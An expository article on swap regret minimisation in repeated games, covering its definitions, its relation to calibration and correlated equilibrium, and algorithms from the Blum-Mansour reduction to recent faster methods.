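# Swap regret minimisation as a restriction on how agents behave

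## Swap regret and external regret

Swap regret measures how much an agent that faces the same decision many times could have gained by replacing a particular action, every time it chose it, with some other particular action. The measure comes from online learning, the part of computer science that studies repeated decisions made without knowing what is coming. Game theorists took it up because an agent's surroundings often consist of other agents. An algorithm minimises swap regret if, over enough rounds, no such replacement would have earned it noticeably more per round.

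The subject matters in practice because sellers on marketplaces such as Airbnb, eBay and Amazon already leave decisions to algorithms. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, suggests that low regret can play the role in the study of algorithmic actors that rationality played in the study of classical ones. Low regret is a relaxed form of rationality, since an agent that always responds optimally also has no regret. There are stronger and weaker measures of regret. External regret, the older and weaker measure, compares the agent's earnings only with what it would have earned by taking the same action every round, so an agent can have low external regret while making the same avoidable mistake every other round.

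### The repeated game

Suppose the same players repeatedly play one game, called the stage game. In each round, all players choose an action at the same time from a finite list, and each receives a payoff, a number that depends on everybody's choice. Rock-paper-scissors is a stage game with three actions. Hartline uses a version in which a win gives a payoff of 1, a loss gives -1 and a tie gives both players -6. The row player's payoffs are as follows.

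| Row player's action | Column plays Rock | Column plays Paper | Column plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | -6 | -1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | -6 | -1 |
| Scissors | -1 | 1 | -6 |

A player may also choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and its payoff is the average payoff under those probabilities. A best response is an action with the highest average payoff against a given behaviour of the others. Scissors is the best response to a column player who always chooses Paper. If the column player chooses Paper half the time and Scissors half the time, the best response is Rock, which averages 0, while Paper averages -3.5 and Scissors -2.5.

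The learner is the agent that picks its actions with a learning algorithm. In the standard model, it learns after each round what payoff each of its actions would have given, and it uses the record of these payoffs to choose its mixed strategy for the next round.

### External regret

If payoffs followed fixed probabilities, there would be a best action, and we could judge a learner by how quickly it found that action. But there may be no best action against a strategic opponent. Roth's *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)* therefore lets an adversary choose any payoffs, and compares the learner's total payoff with what benchmark policies would have earned on the same sequence.

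Comparing the learner with someone who took the best action in every round is too demanding a benchmark. Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* shows that every algorithm can do badly against it. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and in each round the adversary gives a payoff of 1 to the action the algorithm was least likely to choose and 0 to the rest. With $N$ actions, the algorithm chooses the rewarded action with probability at most $1/N$, so after $T$ rounds its expected payoff is at least $T(1 - 1/N)$ below the benchmark, which is nine tenths of the available payoff when there are ten actions.

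External regret, which Hartline calls best-in-hindsight regret, has a benchmark that a learner can hope to match. Write $p_t(i)$ for the probability that the learner gives action $i$ in round $t$, and $r_t(i)$ for what action $i$ pays in that round, given what everyone else does in it. Then

$$\text{external regret} = \max_{j} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(j) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_t(i)\, r_t(i).$$

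External regret is the total that the best single action would have earned if the learner had played it in all $T$ rounds, minus the total the learner earned. Dividing by $T$ gives the regret per round. An algorithm is said to have no external regret if this average goes to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the opponent does.

A learner that never randomises cannot guarantee even low external regret. In Hartline's argument, an opponent who can predict the learner's action gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner earns nothing over $T$ rounds, but it chose at least one action in no more than half of them, and always playing that action would have earned at least $T/2$.

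### Swap regret

The complaint "you should have bought Microsoft all along" is a complaint about external regret. Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, contrast it with another kind: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Here the critic leaves the rest of the investor's trades alone and revises only the purchases of IBM. A swap function $\phi$ is a full set of such revisions. It assigns to each action $i$ the action $\phi(i)$ that should have replaced it every time, and it may leave some actions as they are. Swap regret is the gain from the best swap function:

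$$\text{swap regret} = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_t(i)\,\bigl[\, r_t(\phi(i)) - r_t(i) \,\bigr].$$

A no-swap-regret algorithm is one whose swap regret per round goes to zero against any opponent. Swap regret compares the agent's play with far more alternatives than external regret does. With ten actions, there are ten ways to play one action throughout, but $10^{10}$ swap functions. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) defines swap regret both with fixed replacements and with a table of replacement probabilities. Both definitions give the same maximum, because a random replacement earns an average of what fixed ones earn and so cannot beat the best of them.

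The two measures are easier to compare after some bookkeeping. Let

$$G(i \to j) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(i)\,\bigl[\, r_t(j) - r_t(i) \,\bigr]$$

be the gain from replacing $i$ by $j$ wherever the learner played $i$. Then external regret is $\max_j \sum_i G(i \to j)$, and swap regret is $\sum_i \max_j G(i \to j)$. The ingredients are identical and only the order of the two operations differs. For external regret one replacement $j$ has to serve for every action at once, whereas for swap regret each action gets the replacement that suits it best. Swap regret is therefore never the smaller of the two, and an algorithm that keeps it low keeps external regret low as well.

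The converse fails in rock-paper-scissors with a large penalty for ties. Suppose play alternates between (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors), with the row player's action listed first. The row player wins 1, then loses 1, and averages 0. Playing Rock throughout would also have averaged 0, because Rock loses to Paper and beats Scissors. Playing Paper throughout would have tied every other round and averaged -3.5, and Scissors would have averaged -2.5. No fixed action does better than 0, so the row player's external regret is 0.

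Yet whenever the row player chose Paper, the column player chose Scissors. Playing Rock in those rounds would have turned a loss of 1 into a win of 1, a gain of 2 in half the rounds, or an average of 1 per round. In the other half, the row player's Scissors beat Paper, so no other action could have done better. The best swap function therefore replaces Paper with Rock and keeps Scissors, giving a swap regret of 1 per round. The table gives every gain $G(i \to j)$, divided by the number of rounds.

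| Action played | Replaced by Rock | Replaced by Paper | Replaced by Scissors | Best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (never played) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | -2.5 | 1 |
| Scissors | -1 | -3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | -3.5 | -2.5 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the largest of the first three sums is external regret and the last entry is swap regret. The mistake doesn't show up in the Rock column's sum because switching to Rock in every round would gain exactly as much in the Paper rounds as it would lose in the Scissors rounds. The column player makes the same mistake, since the game is symmetric and each player loses every other round by playing Paper against Scissors.

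### Internal regret

Between the two measures stands internal regret, for which the critic may replace only one action by one other:

$$\text{internal regret} = \max_{i,j} G(i \to j).$$

A player has no internal regret if, as *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes it, the player has no external regret on the rounds in which it chose any one given action. In the rock-paper-scissors example a single replacement does all the work, so internal regret equals swap regret at 1 per round. In general they differ, within limits that *On Local Regret* (2012) sets out:

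$$\text{internal regret} \;\le\; \text{swap regret} \;\le\; N \times \text{internal regret}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because replacing one action is a special case of a swap function. The right-hand inequality holds because swap regret is a sum of $N$ terms, one for each action, and none exceeds the largest single gain.

When the number of actions is fixed and the number of rounds grows, the factor $N$ does not matter, because if either internal or swap regret per round vanishes, so does the other. This is why many writers use the names interchangeably. The factor matters a lot when there are many actions and the tolerated regret is small but not zero, a case that Peng and Rubinstein (2023) examine in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*. Suppose a learner always chooses uniformly at random among 1,000 actions, one of which always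 gives a reward of 1 while the rest always give 0. It plays each bad action a thousandth of the time, so replacing any one of them with the good action gains only 0.001 per round, which is its internal regret. Replacing all of them gains 0.999 per round, which is its swap regret. Peng and Rubinstein also trace how loosely the literature has used these terms. The 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that most authors cite for internal regret does not contain the phrase, and its definition is closer to what is now called swap regret.

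### Why two actions are not enough to tell them apart

The example needed three actions because, with only two, low external regret implies low swap regret, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*.

Call the actions $a$ and $b$. There are only four swap functions. One changes nothing and gains nothing. One sends everything to $a$, which alters only the rounds in which the learner played $b$, and so gains $G(b \to a)$. One sends everything to $b$ and gains $G(a \to b)$. The last exchanges the two actions and gains

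$$G(a \to b) + G(b \to a).$$

A learner with low external regret has little to gain from always playing $a$ or from always playing $b$, so each term in the sum is small. If external regret is at most $R$, with $R \geq 0$, then swap regret is at most $2R$, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds if $R$ does.

The proof works because switching to $a$ leaves the $a$ rounds unchanged, so no loss there can offset a gain in the $b$ rounds. In the three-action example, switching to Rock changed both the Paper rounds and the Scissors rounds, and the loss in one offset the gain in the other. For a learner with only two actions, such as buying or not buying at a posted price, having no swap regret requires nothing beyond having no external regret.

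### What an agent's choices reveal about what it knew

Swap regret can also be read as a condition on how an agent uses information. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) start from the idea that useful information should eventually make an agent's behaviour vary. An agent that takes different actions in different rounds has in effect sorted the rounds into groups, one for each action. If the best action differs between groups, the agent was acting on something relevant, whether a private signal, a pattern it had spotted or luck. Low swap regret means that within each group the agent did nearly as well as any single action would have done, so it made good use of the distinctions its behaviour drew between rounds.

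In the example, the row player played Paper exactly when the column player played Scissors, so anyone who knew the row player's action could have named the column player's. Yet the row player lost half the time. External regret doesn't capture this failure, because it compares the row player's results with those of a single fixed action, which ignores the pattern linking the two players' actions.

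On this reading, the standard also demands little of an agent that doesn't act on what it knows. Suppose the column player still alternates between Paper and Scissors, and the row player knows this but plays Rock every round. The row player averages 0, as before, but its swap regret is now 0 instead of 1, because it always plays the same action and Rock is the best single action. A row player that used the pattern, playing Scissors against Paper and Rock against Scissors, would win every round. Its swap regret would also be 0, but its external regret would be -1 per round, since it earns 1 per round and always playing Rock would average 0.

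Camara and colleagues treat this as a defect. They compare the informed agent to a hare that has an hour to cover a mile. The deadline makes a tortoise hurry, but the hare can run in circles and still meet it. They then define a stronger condition, under which information that an agent would have revealed in other circumstances also counts against it. Negative external regret is a useful sign that an agent has private information, and their formal definition of an agent without private information requires that its external regret not be negative.

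### Where the idea came from: calibrated forecasts

The idea of regretting a swap grew out of weather forecasting. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a minimal condition for a trustworthy forecaster: over all the days on which the forecast was a 70 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about 70 per cent, and likewise for every other figure. Such a forecaster is well calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, carried the condition over to games, where a player forecasts an opponent's next move. For a forecast $q$, a list of probabilities $q_j$ for the opponent's actions, let $n_t(q)$ be the number of rounds up to $t$ in which the player issued that forecast, and let $\rho_t(q, j)$ be the share of those rounds in which the opponent went on to play $j$. The player is calibrated if, for every $j$,

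$$\sum_{q} \bigl|\rho_t(q,j) - q_j\bigr| \, \frac{n_t(q)}{t} \;\longrightarrow\; 0 .$$

The sum is the average gap between forecast and fact, weighted by how often the player made each forecast.

If the player chooses a best response to its calibrated forecast in every round, its swap regret per round vanishes. For any action $x$, the forecasts in the rounds where the player chose $x$ all belong to the set of mixed strategies against which $x$ is a best response. This set is convex, so it also contains the average of those forecasts. Calibration makes the opponent's actual frequencies over these rounds approach that average. In the limit, $x$ is therefore a best response to the opponent's actual play in those rounds, and replacing it with another action would have gained nothing. Foster and Vohra used this argument to show that when both players behave this way, their joint play approaches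 the set of correlated equilibria, the joint distributions of play in which no player gains by replacing an action whenever that action is recommended to it.

The argument above also requires the player to break ties between equally good responses in the same way every time. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins 1 from the other if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In their example, each player always forecasts that the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, so either response is optimal, and both happen to show heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the player who wants a mismatch loses every round and would have gained 2 per round by exchanging heads and tails. The argument fails because this player's choices follow a pattern absent from its forecasts, so the rounds in which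 it plays heads are not a fair sample of the rounds with that forecast.

Minimising swap regret also produces calibrated forecasts. Treat each possible forecast as an action, and penalise a forecaster by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Suppose it said 70 per cent on a hundred days and rain fell on forty of them. Its average penalty is 0.33. Had it said 40 per cent on those days, the penalty would have been 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.4, so if a forecaster cannot reduce its penalty by swapping one figure for another, its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies of rain. Foster and Vohra used this principle to build a randomised forecaster. With $k$ possible forecasts, its regret for having used any one of them in place of any other grows no faster than $\sqrt{2kT}$,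 which implies calibration.

Calibration is a stronger condition than low swap regret requires. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, note that a given agent needs forecasts to be right on average only over the rounds in which they lead it to take a given action. This means one condition for each action, which is usually far fewer than one for every possible forecast. They also note that an algorithm can hold swap regret to growth of order $\sqrt{T}$, while Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no forecaster can guarantee a calibration error that grows more slowly than about $T^{0.528}$, even for a single yes-or-no event. Most later algorithms minimise swap regret directly, without forecasts.

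### Fixed opponents, and the Stackelberg value

Both external and swap regret hold the opponents' moves fixed. The payoff $r_t(j)$ is what action $j$ would have earned against the moves the others actually made in round $t$. In the example, the column player kept playing Scissors when Rock replaced Paper, but a real opponent might have noticed the change and moved to Paper. Camara and colleagues call such measures "non-policy" regret, in contrast to policy regret, which accounts for how others would have responded. They observe that an agent who does well by policy regret can easily do badly by non-policy regret. A buyer who turns down a fair price today in the hope of a lower one tomorrow builds up regret by these formulas even if the plan succeeds, which is a real drawback of using them to judge agents whose opponents adapt.

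A player's Stackelberg value in a stage game measures what that player can achieve by shaping the other's response. It is the most the player can earn by committing first to a fixed, possibly random, strategy to which the other best-responds. If the other player has several best responses, Deng and colleagues' definition assumes they choose the one that is best for the player who commits. The value is never lower than what the committing player would get in a Nash equilibrium, where each side best-responds to the other and nobody commits.

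For example, suppose the first player, who can commit to a strategy, chooses Up or Down, and the second player chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are (2, 1) for Up and Left, (4, 0) for Up and Right, (1, 0) for Down and Left, and (3, 1) for Down and Right. Up gives the first player a higher payoff whatever the second player does, so without commitment the outcome is Up and Left, and the first player gets 2. If the first player instead commits to tossing a fair coin between Up and Down, Right becomes a best response. When the second player chooses Right, the first player averages 3.5, the Stackelberg value.

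## Algorithms that keep swap regret low

The usual way to keep swap regret low is to run several copies of an algorithm that only keeps external regret low and combine their recommendations. The standard choice for the copies is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge.

### Exponential weights

An agent that learns from past payoffs by always playing the current leader, the action with the highest total so far, never randomises. An opponent can therefore predict the agent's choices and keep its external regret high.

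Exponential weights shifts probability towards the leader gradually. Let $U_{t-1}(i)$ be the total that action $i$ would have earned before round $t$. The learner plays action $i$ with probability

$$p_t(i) = \frac{(1+\eta)^{U_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_{j}(1+\eta)^{U_{t-1}(j)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If two actions have totals of 3 and 1, a learning rate of 1 gives them weights of 8 and 2, and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A learning rate of 0.1 gives about 0.55 and 0.45. A high rate finds a good action sooner, but it also makes the learner easier to mislead.

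For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives the guarantee that the learner's expected total is at least $(1-\eta)$ times the total of the best fixed action, minus $(\ln N)/\eta$. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ balances the two losses and keeps external regret per round below

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}.$$

With 10 actions and a target of 0.1 per round, this bound requires about 920 rounds. The number of rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the number of actions, so 1,000 actions need three times as many rounds as 10.

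### One component for each action

Swap regret is measured separately for each action, so a learner keeps it low if it has low external regret on the rounds in which it played each action. This suggests building the learner from one copy of exponential weights per action.

The component for Paper should govern the rounds in which the learner plays Paper, but it may recommend playing Rock in those rounds, which creates a circularity. Blum and Mansour remove it by choosing the learner's mixed strategy so that it agrees with the components' recommendations on average. Each round has four steps.

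1. Each component $i$ recommends a mixed strategy, in which action $j$ has probability $q_t(i,j)$. These recommendations form the rows of a matrix.
2. The learner finds probabilities $p_t$ that satisfy $p_t(j) = \sum_i p_t(i)\,q_t(i,j)$ for every action $j$.
3. The learner draws its action from $p_t$ and then observes the payoff $r_t(j)$ of every action.
4. The learner credits component $i$ with a payoff of $p_t(i)\,r_t(j)$ for each action $j$.

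The probabilities in step 2 are a stationary distribution of the matrix. If row $i$ gives the chances of moving from action $i$ to each action, one move leaves this distribution unchanged. Every matrix of this kind has a stationary distribution. The learner could instead pick component $i$ with probability $p_t(i)$ and follow its recommendation, and it would play each action with the same probability as before.

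Suppose a round has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and component $a$ recommends (0.7, 0.3) while component $b$ recommends (0.6, 0.4). The stationary distribution is (2/3, 1/3), because $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.6 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. If action $a$ then has a payoff of 1 and $b$ a payoff of 0, the learner's expected payoff is 2/3. Component $a$ receives a credit of 2/3 for action $a$, and its recommendation gets 0.7 of that, or about 0.467. Component $b$ receives a credit of 1/3 for action $a$, and its recommendation gets 0.6 of that, or 0.2. The two amounts add up to 2/3, the learner's expected payoff. If the learner had instead played each action half the time, its expected payoff would have been 0.5 while the components' total was 0.65, so a guarantee about the components would have implied little about the learner.

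The proof that the regrets add up rests on this balance. Suppose component $i$ has external regret of at most $R_i$ on the payoffs credited to it. Then for any swap function $\phi$,

$$\sum_{t} p_t(i) \sum_{j} q_t(i,j)\, r_t(j) \;\ge\; \sum_{t} p_t(i)\, r_t(\phi(i)) \;-\; R_i .$$

We now add these inequalities over all components. By step 2, the left-hand sides sum to $\sum_t \sum_j p_t(j)\,r_t(j)$, the learner's expected total. The right-hand sides sum to what the learner would have earned under $\phi$, minus $\sum_i R_i$. The learner's swap regret is therefore at most $\sum_i R_i$. The argument does not depend on exponential weights, so any algorithm with low external regret can serve as a component.

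### The price in rounds

Adding $N$ copies of the bound for exponential weights gives swap regret of at most $2N\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ per round. From this, Roth (2025), in *Minimizing Swap Regret*, derives that reaching a target of $\epsilon$ requires $4N^2(\ln N)/\epsilon^2$ rounds, or about 92,000 with 10 actions and a target of 0.1.

That count is too pessimistic, because the components share the payoffs. The credits to component $i$ cannot exceed $T_i = \sum_t p_t(i)$, the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays $i$, and the $T_i$ add up to $T$. A component that adapts its learning rate has regret of order $\sqrt{T_i \ln N}$, and the sum of the $N$ values $\sqrt{T_i}$ is at most $\sqrt{NT}$. Hartline states the resulting bound on swap regret per round as

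$$2\sqrt{\frac{N\ln N}{T}}.$$

With 10 actions and a target of 0.1, this requires about 9,200 rounds, ten times as many as for external regret. In general, the factor is $N$, the number of actions.

Blum and Mansour also showed that a learner cannot avoid this dependence on $N$ if regret is measured on the actions it draws and the adversary can react to them. Their adversary makes each action pay 0 once the learner has played it $8T/N$ times. Until then, half the actions pay 0 or 1 with equal probability and the other half always pay 1/2. The learner therefore has to keep switching to new actions, playing each for only about $T/N$ rounds. In those rounds, some other action will have done better by about $\sqrt{T/N}$ through chance. Summed over $N$ actions, the regret is of order $\sqrt{TN}$.

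Luck can also make swap regret a poor guide to good play. In another of Blum and Mansour's examples, every action pays 1 with probability one half, except that each action in turn has an advantage of $1/T$ for a block of $T/N$ rounds. The policy with the highest expected payoff moves to the favoured action at the start of each block. Compared with never moving, this raises the expected total payoff by less than 1, but it also raises swap regret from order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ to order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$. An agent that cared only about swap regret would therefore stay with one action, despite the lower expected payoff.

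### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a rule that needs no components in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, seven years before the reduction appeared. After playing $j$, the player calculates, for every other action $k$, how much more it would have earned per round so far if it had played $k$ whenever it played $j$. It switches to each $k$ with a positive gain with probability equal to that gain divided by a constant $\mu$, and repeats $j$ with the remaining probability. The constant must be large enough that the probability of repeating $j$ is always positive.

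In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the row player's only regret was 1 per round for not having replaced Paper with Rock. If $\mu$ is 30 and it has just played Paper, it switches to Rock with probability 1/30 and otherwise plays Paper again. If it has just played Scissors, it plays Scissors again.

The rule is easy to compute, since the player only keeps a running average for each pair of actions. When all players use it, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. However, the rule is not a no-swap-regret algorithm, because, as Hart and Mas-Colell note, an opponent who knows it can keep the player's regrets positive.

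They also give a version that works against any opponent, in which the player uses the stationary distribution of the switching probabilities as its mixed strategy. Write $R(j,k)$ for the positive part of the average gain from replacing $j$ by $k$. Stationarity means that for every action $k$,

$$\sum_{j} p(j)\,R(j,k) \;=\; p(k) \sum_{j} R(k,j).$$

Suppose we weight each gain in the next round by the corresponding $R(j,k)$ and add up the results. In the expected sum, the positive coefficient on the payoff of action $k$ is the left-hand side of the equation, and the negative coefficient is the right-hand side. The two sides are equal, so the payoff cancels and the expected sum is zero whatever the opponent does.

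The regrets form a vector, and each round adds a step that is, on average, at right angles to the vector's positive part. By Pythagoras's theorem, $T$ steps of length 1, each at right angles to the displacement so far, end only $\sqrt{T}$ from the start. Average regret therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. However, the player must again solve for a stationary distribution in every round, which Hart and Mas-Colell had wanted to avoid.

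### Copies that learn at different speeds

Blum and Mansour left open whether a learner could reach low swap regret in far fewer rounds if regret is calculated from its mixed strategies instead of the actions it draws. In 2023 two groups independently found that it could, when there are many actions and the regret target is loose.

Peng and Rubinstein's algorithm builds on the fact that a learner with a constant mixed strategy has no more swap regret than external regret. A swap function replaces each action with a fixed action, so the learner would earn a weighted average of the fixed actions' totals, which can't exceed the best total. But a learner must change its strategy to learn, so the algorithm runs $K$ copies of exponential weights at different speeds and gives each copy equal weight in its mixed strategy. Copy $k$ updates every $H^{k-1}$ rounds and restarts after $H^k$ rounds, so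 the first copy updates every round and each later copy updates $H$ times less often than the one before. The whole game lasts $T = H^K$ rounds.

To see why this works, let $A_k$ be the total from choosing, with hindsight, the best single action for each block of $H^k$ rounds. Copy $k$ holds its strategy constant over blocks of $H^{k-1}$ rounds, so no swap function could have raised its earnings above $A_{k-1}$. Between restarts it has low external regret, so it earns at least $A_k - \delta T$, where $\delta = 2\sqrt{(\ln N)/H}$. Its swap regret is therefore at most

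$$A_{k-1} - A_k + \delta T .$$

When these bounds are averaged over the $K$ copies, all the intermediate totals cancel and leave $(A_0 - A_K)/K + \delta T$. Since $A_0$ is at most $T$, swap regret per round is at most $1/K + \delta$. Taking $K = 2/\epsilon$ and $H = 16(\ln N)/\epsilon^2$ brings it down to $\epsilon$ after

$$\left(\frac{16\ln N}{\epsilon^2}\right)^{2/\epsilon}$$

rounds. The number of actions now appears only through its logarithm, but the target appears in the exponent. The table shows how much this matters.

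| Method | Rounds required | 10 actions, target 0.1 | $10^{100}$ actions, target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights (external regret only) | $4(\ln N)/\epsilon^2$ | 920 | 3,700 |
| One component for each action | $4N(\ln N)/\epsilon^2$ | 9,200 | $4\times 10^{103}$ |
| Copies at different speeds | $(16(\ln N)/\epsilon^2)^{2/\epsilon}$ | $2\times 10^{71}$ | $5\times 10^{16}$ |

These are upper bounds, and a learner may need fewer rounds in a particular game. Even at the loose target of 0.5, the newer method's bound is smaller only when a player has more than about 13 billion actions. Games like poker can have that many, because an action here is a complete plan for every situation a player might face.

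Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, found nearly the same algorithm and stated it more generally. If some algorithm brings external regret down to $\epsilon$ in $M$ rounds, theirs brings swap regret down to $\epsilon + 1/K$ in $M^K$ rounds. The number of actions does not appear in this bound, so the result extends to infinite action sets where low external regret is possible. The algorithm also needs less computation than the older reductions. With $N$ actions, the average work per round is proportional to $N$, because the learner no longer has to find a stationary distribution. Dagan and colleagues put the total work for the older reductions at $N^3$ or more.

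Both groups proved that the exponential dependence on the target is unavoidable. Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound says that some sequence of payoffs, chosen without watching the learner, forces total swap regret of at least order

$$\min\left\{\frac{T}{\log T},\; \sqrt{N^{1-o(1)}\,T}\right\},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that vanishes as $N$ grows. When the first term is the smaller, regret per round falls no faster than $1/\log T$, so the number of rounds grows exponentially in $1/\epsilon$. When the second is the smaller, the number of rounds grows almost in proportion to $N$. A learner facing arbitrary payoffs has to accept one or the other.

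The saving also disappears if regret is measured on the actions the learner draws, because Blum and Mansour's lower bound then applies and the learner needs on the order of $N/\epsilon^2$ rounds for any regret target.

### Actions that resemble one another

These lower bounds allow the payoffs of different actions to be unrelated, but in practice payoffs are often related. For example, forecasting a 70 per cent chance of rain will score much like forecasting 71 per cent. In *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration*, Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) study games in which each action corresponds to a point in $d$-dimensional space and payoffs depend linearly on that point. They let the critic replace any point by any other, and call the resulting measure full swap regret. Their algorithm covers the space with a finite grid and runs a version of Blum and Mansour's reduction on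 it.

The method's full swap regret over $T$ rounds in $d$ dimensions grows as $T^{(d+1)/(d+3)}$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of actions. Reducing average regret per round to $\epsilon$ takes about $(1/\epsilon)^{(d+3)/2}$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching 0.1 takes about 1,000 rounds in three dimensions and a million in nine. The method suits games with many actions but few dimensions.

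The rates also depend on the shape of the losses. In one dimension, where the learner picks a number between 0 and 1, swap regret can be held to about $\sqrt{T}$ if the loss is linear in that number. For smooth losses that curve upwards strongly, such as the squared error of a forecast, Fishelson and colleagues achieved about $T^{1/3}$. Yet for convex losses in general, which include both kinds, the best known rate was $T^{2/3}$, worse than either.

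Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, closed the gap with an algorithm whose expected swap regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. No algorithm can beat $\sqrt{T}$ for this class. The difficulty had been choosing the grid. If the best number is the same in every round but lies halfway between two grid points, the learner loses half the spacing each time, so the grid needs about $\sqrt{T}$ points. But if the losses are noisy, a grid of $m$ points leaves only about $T/m$ rounds for each, and chance alone can produce regret of order $\sqrt{Tm}$, so the grid should have very few points. Hu and colleagues use grids of several widths at once, fine ones for predictable losses and coarse ones for widely scattered losses.

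In high dimensions, full swap regret takes too long to minimise, so a common alternative is to limit the replacements that the learner's strategies are compared with. Linear swap regret allows only replacements that stretch, rotate or shift the whole set of strategies uniformly and keep it within itself. For a finite list of actions, this is equivalent to full swap regret, because every swap function acts on mixed strategies in this way. For other convex sets, low linear swap regret is a weaker guarantee than low full swap regret, but a learner can achieve it much sooner.

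*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that keeps linear swap regret to order $d\sqrt{T}$. The only earlier efficient algorithm for general convex sets had a bound of at least order $d^4\sqrt{T}$. In ten dimensions with a target average regret of 0.1, and again leaving out constants, the new bound requires $10^4$ rounds and the earlier one at least $10^{10}$. The paper also proves that for some sets no learner can do better than order $d\sqrt{T}$ once the game is long enough.

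Their algorithm compares the learner's actual record with an invented one in which every loss meets a best response. The invented record has no linear swap regret, so the learner only has to keep its own record close to it. In each round the learner

- solves a two-player zero-sum game built from the gap between the two records, which yields a strategy for itself and a worst-case loss,
- plays that strategy and adds the real outcome to its own record,
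- adds the worst-case loss, paired with a best response to it, to the invented record.

The minimax theorem ensures that the change in the gap never points in the direction of the gap so far, whatever loss the adversary chooses. As in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof, the gap can then grow only as $\sqrt{T}$. The same algorithm keeps profile swap regret low, a related measure that matters against strategic opponents. Its main drawback is that it must first transform the set of strategies into a rounder shape, which may take a long time to compute.

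### What the agent has to observe

Apart from the zero-sum step just described, these methods all use the payoffs of actions the learner did not take. An agent that knows its own payoff table and sees the others' moves can work these out without knowing what the others want. But a commuter who takes one route to work learns only how long that route took, and a seller who posts one price may learn only what that price brought in. Computer scientists call this limited feedback the bandit setting, after the slot machine.

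The standard remedy is to estimate the missing payoffs. If the learner plays an action with probability 0.2 and receives 0.6, it records an estimate of $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for that action and 0 for all the others. The action's estimate is 3 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true 0.6. Rarely played actions produce very large estimates when they are played, so the learner must also try every action now and then. For external regret, Hartline cites a bound of $2.63\sqrt{(N\ln N)/T}$ per round. With 10 actions, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 16,000 rounds, compared with 920 when the learner sees every payoff.

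Regret matching can be adapted in a similar way. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, a player knows only its own actions and the payoffs it has received, not even the number of other players. It estimates what action $k$ would have earned in place of action $j$ from the rounds in which it played $k$, adjusting for how likely it was to play $j$ and $k$ in those rounds.

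The reduction needs more care because the learner draws its action from $p_t$, not from a single component's recommendation, so a component may receive the payoff of an action to which it gave no probability. Blum and Mansour divide the observed payoff among the components according to how much each contributed to the chance of that action, and stationarity makes the shares add up to one. Their bound on total swap regret is of order $N\sqrt{NT\log N}$, so reducing average swap regret to $\epsilon$ takes about $N^3(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ rounds. Later work reduced this to roughly $N^2/\epsilon^2$. For a fixed, loose target $\epsilon$, Dagan and colleagues need a number of rounds proportional to $N$, up to logarithmic factors. A learner cannot do much better when actions are unrelated, since it has to try each action to learn its payoff.

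When actions share parts, one payoff carries information about many of them. Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, consider a learner that picks up to $m$ items from a list of $d$, such as the road segments that make up a route, and sees only the total payoff. Choosing 10 items out of 100 already gives about $1.7\times 10^{13}$ actions. Their algorithm estimates the payoffs of single items and feeds the estimates to copies that learn at different speeds. Its total swap regret is of order

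$$\frac{T\log(d\log T)}{\log T},$$

which avoids any dependence on the number of combinations as such. Progress is slow, however: since regret per round falls roughly as $1/\log T$, halving it means squaring the number of rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the environment fixes all payoffs before play begins, so it does not cover an opponent that reacts to the learner's moves.

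## What happens when every agent minimises swap regret

When every player of a game keeps its swap regret low, their joint play, averaged over the rounds, approaches a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a two-player game, a hypothetical mediator draws a pair of actions from a publicly known joint distribution and privately recommends to each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player, on hearing its recommendation, can gain by playing something else while the other obeys. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing its recommendation, while the other obeys.

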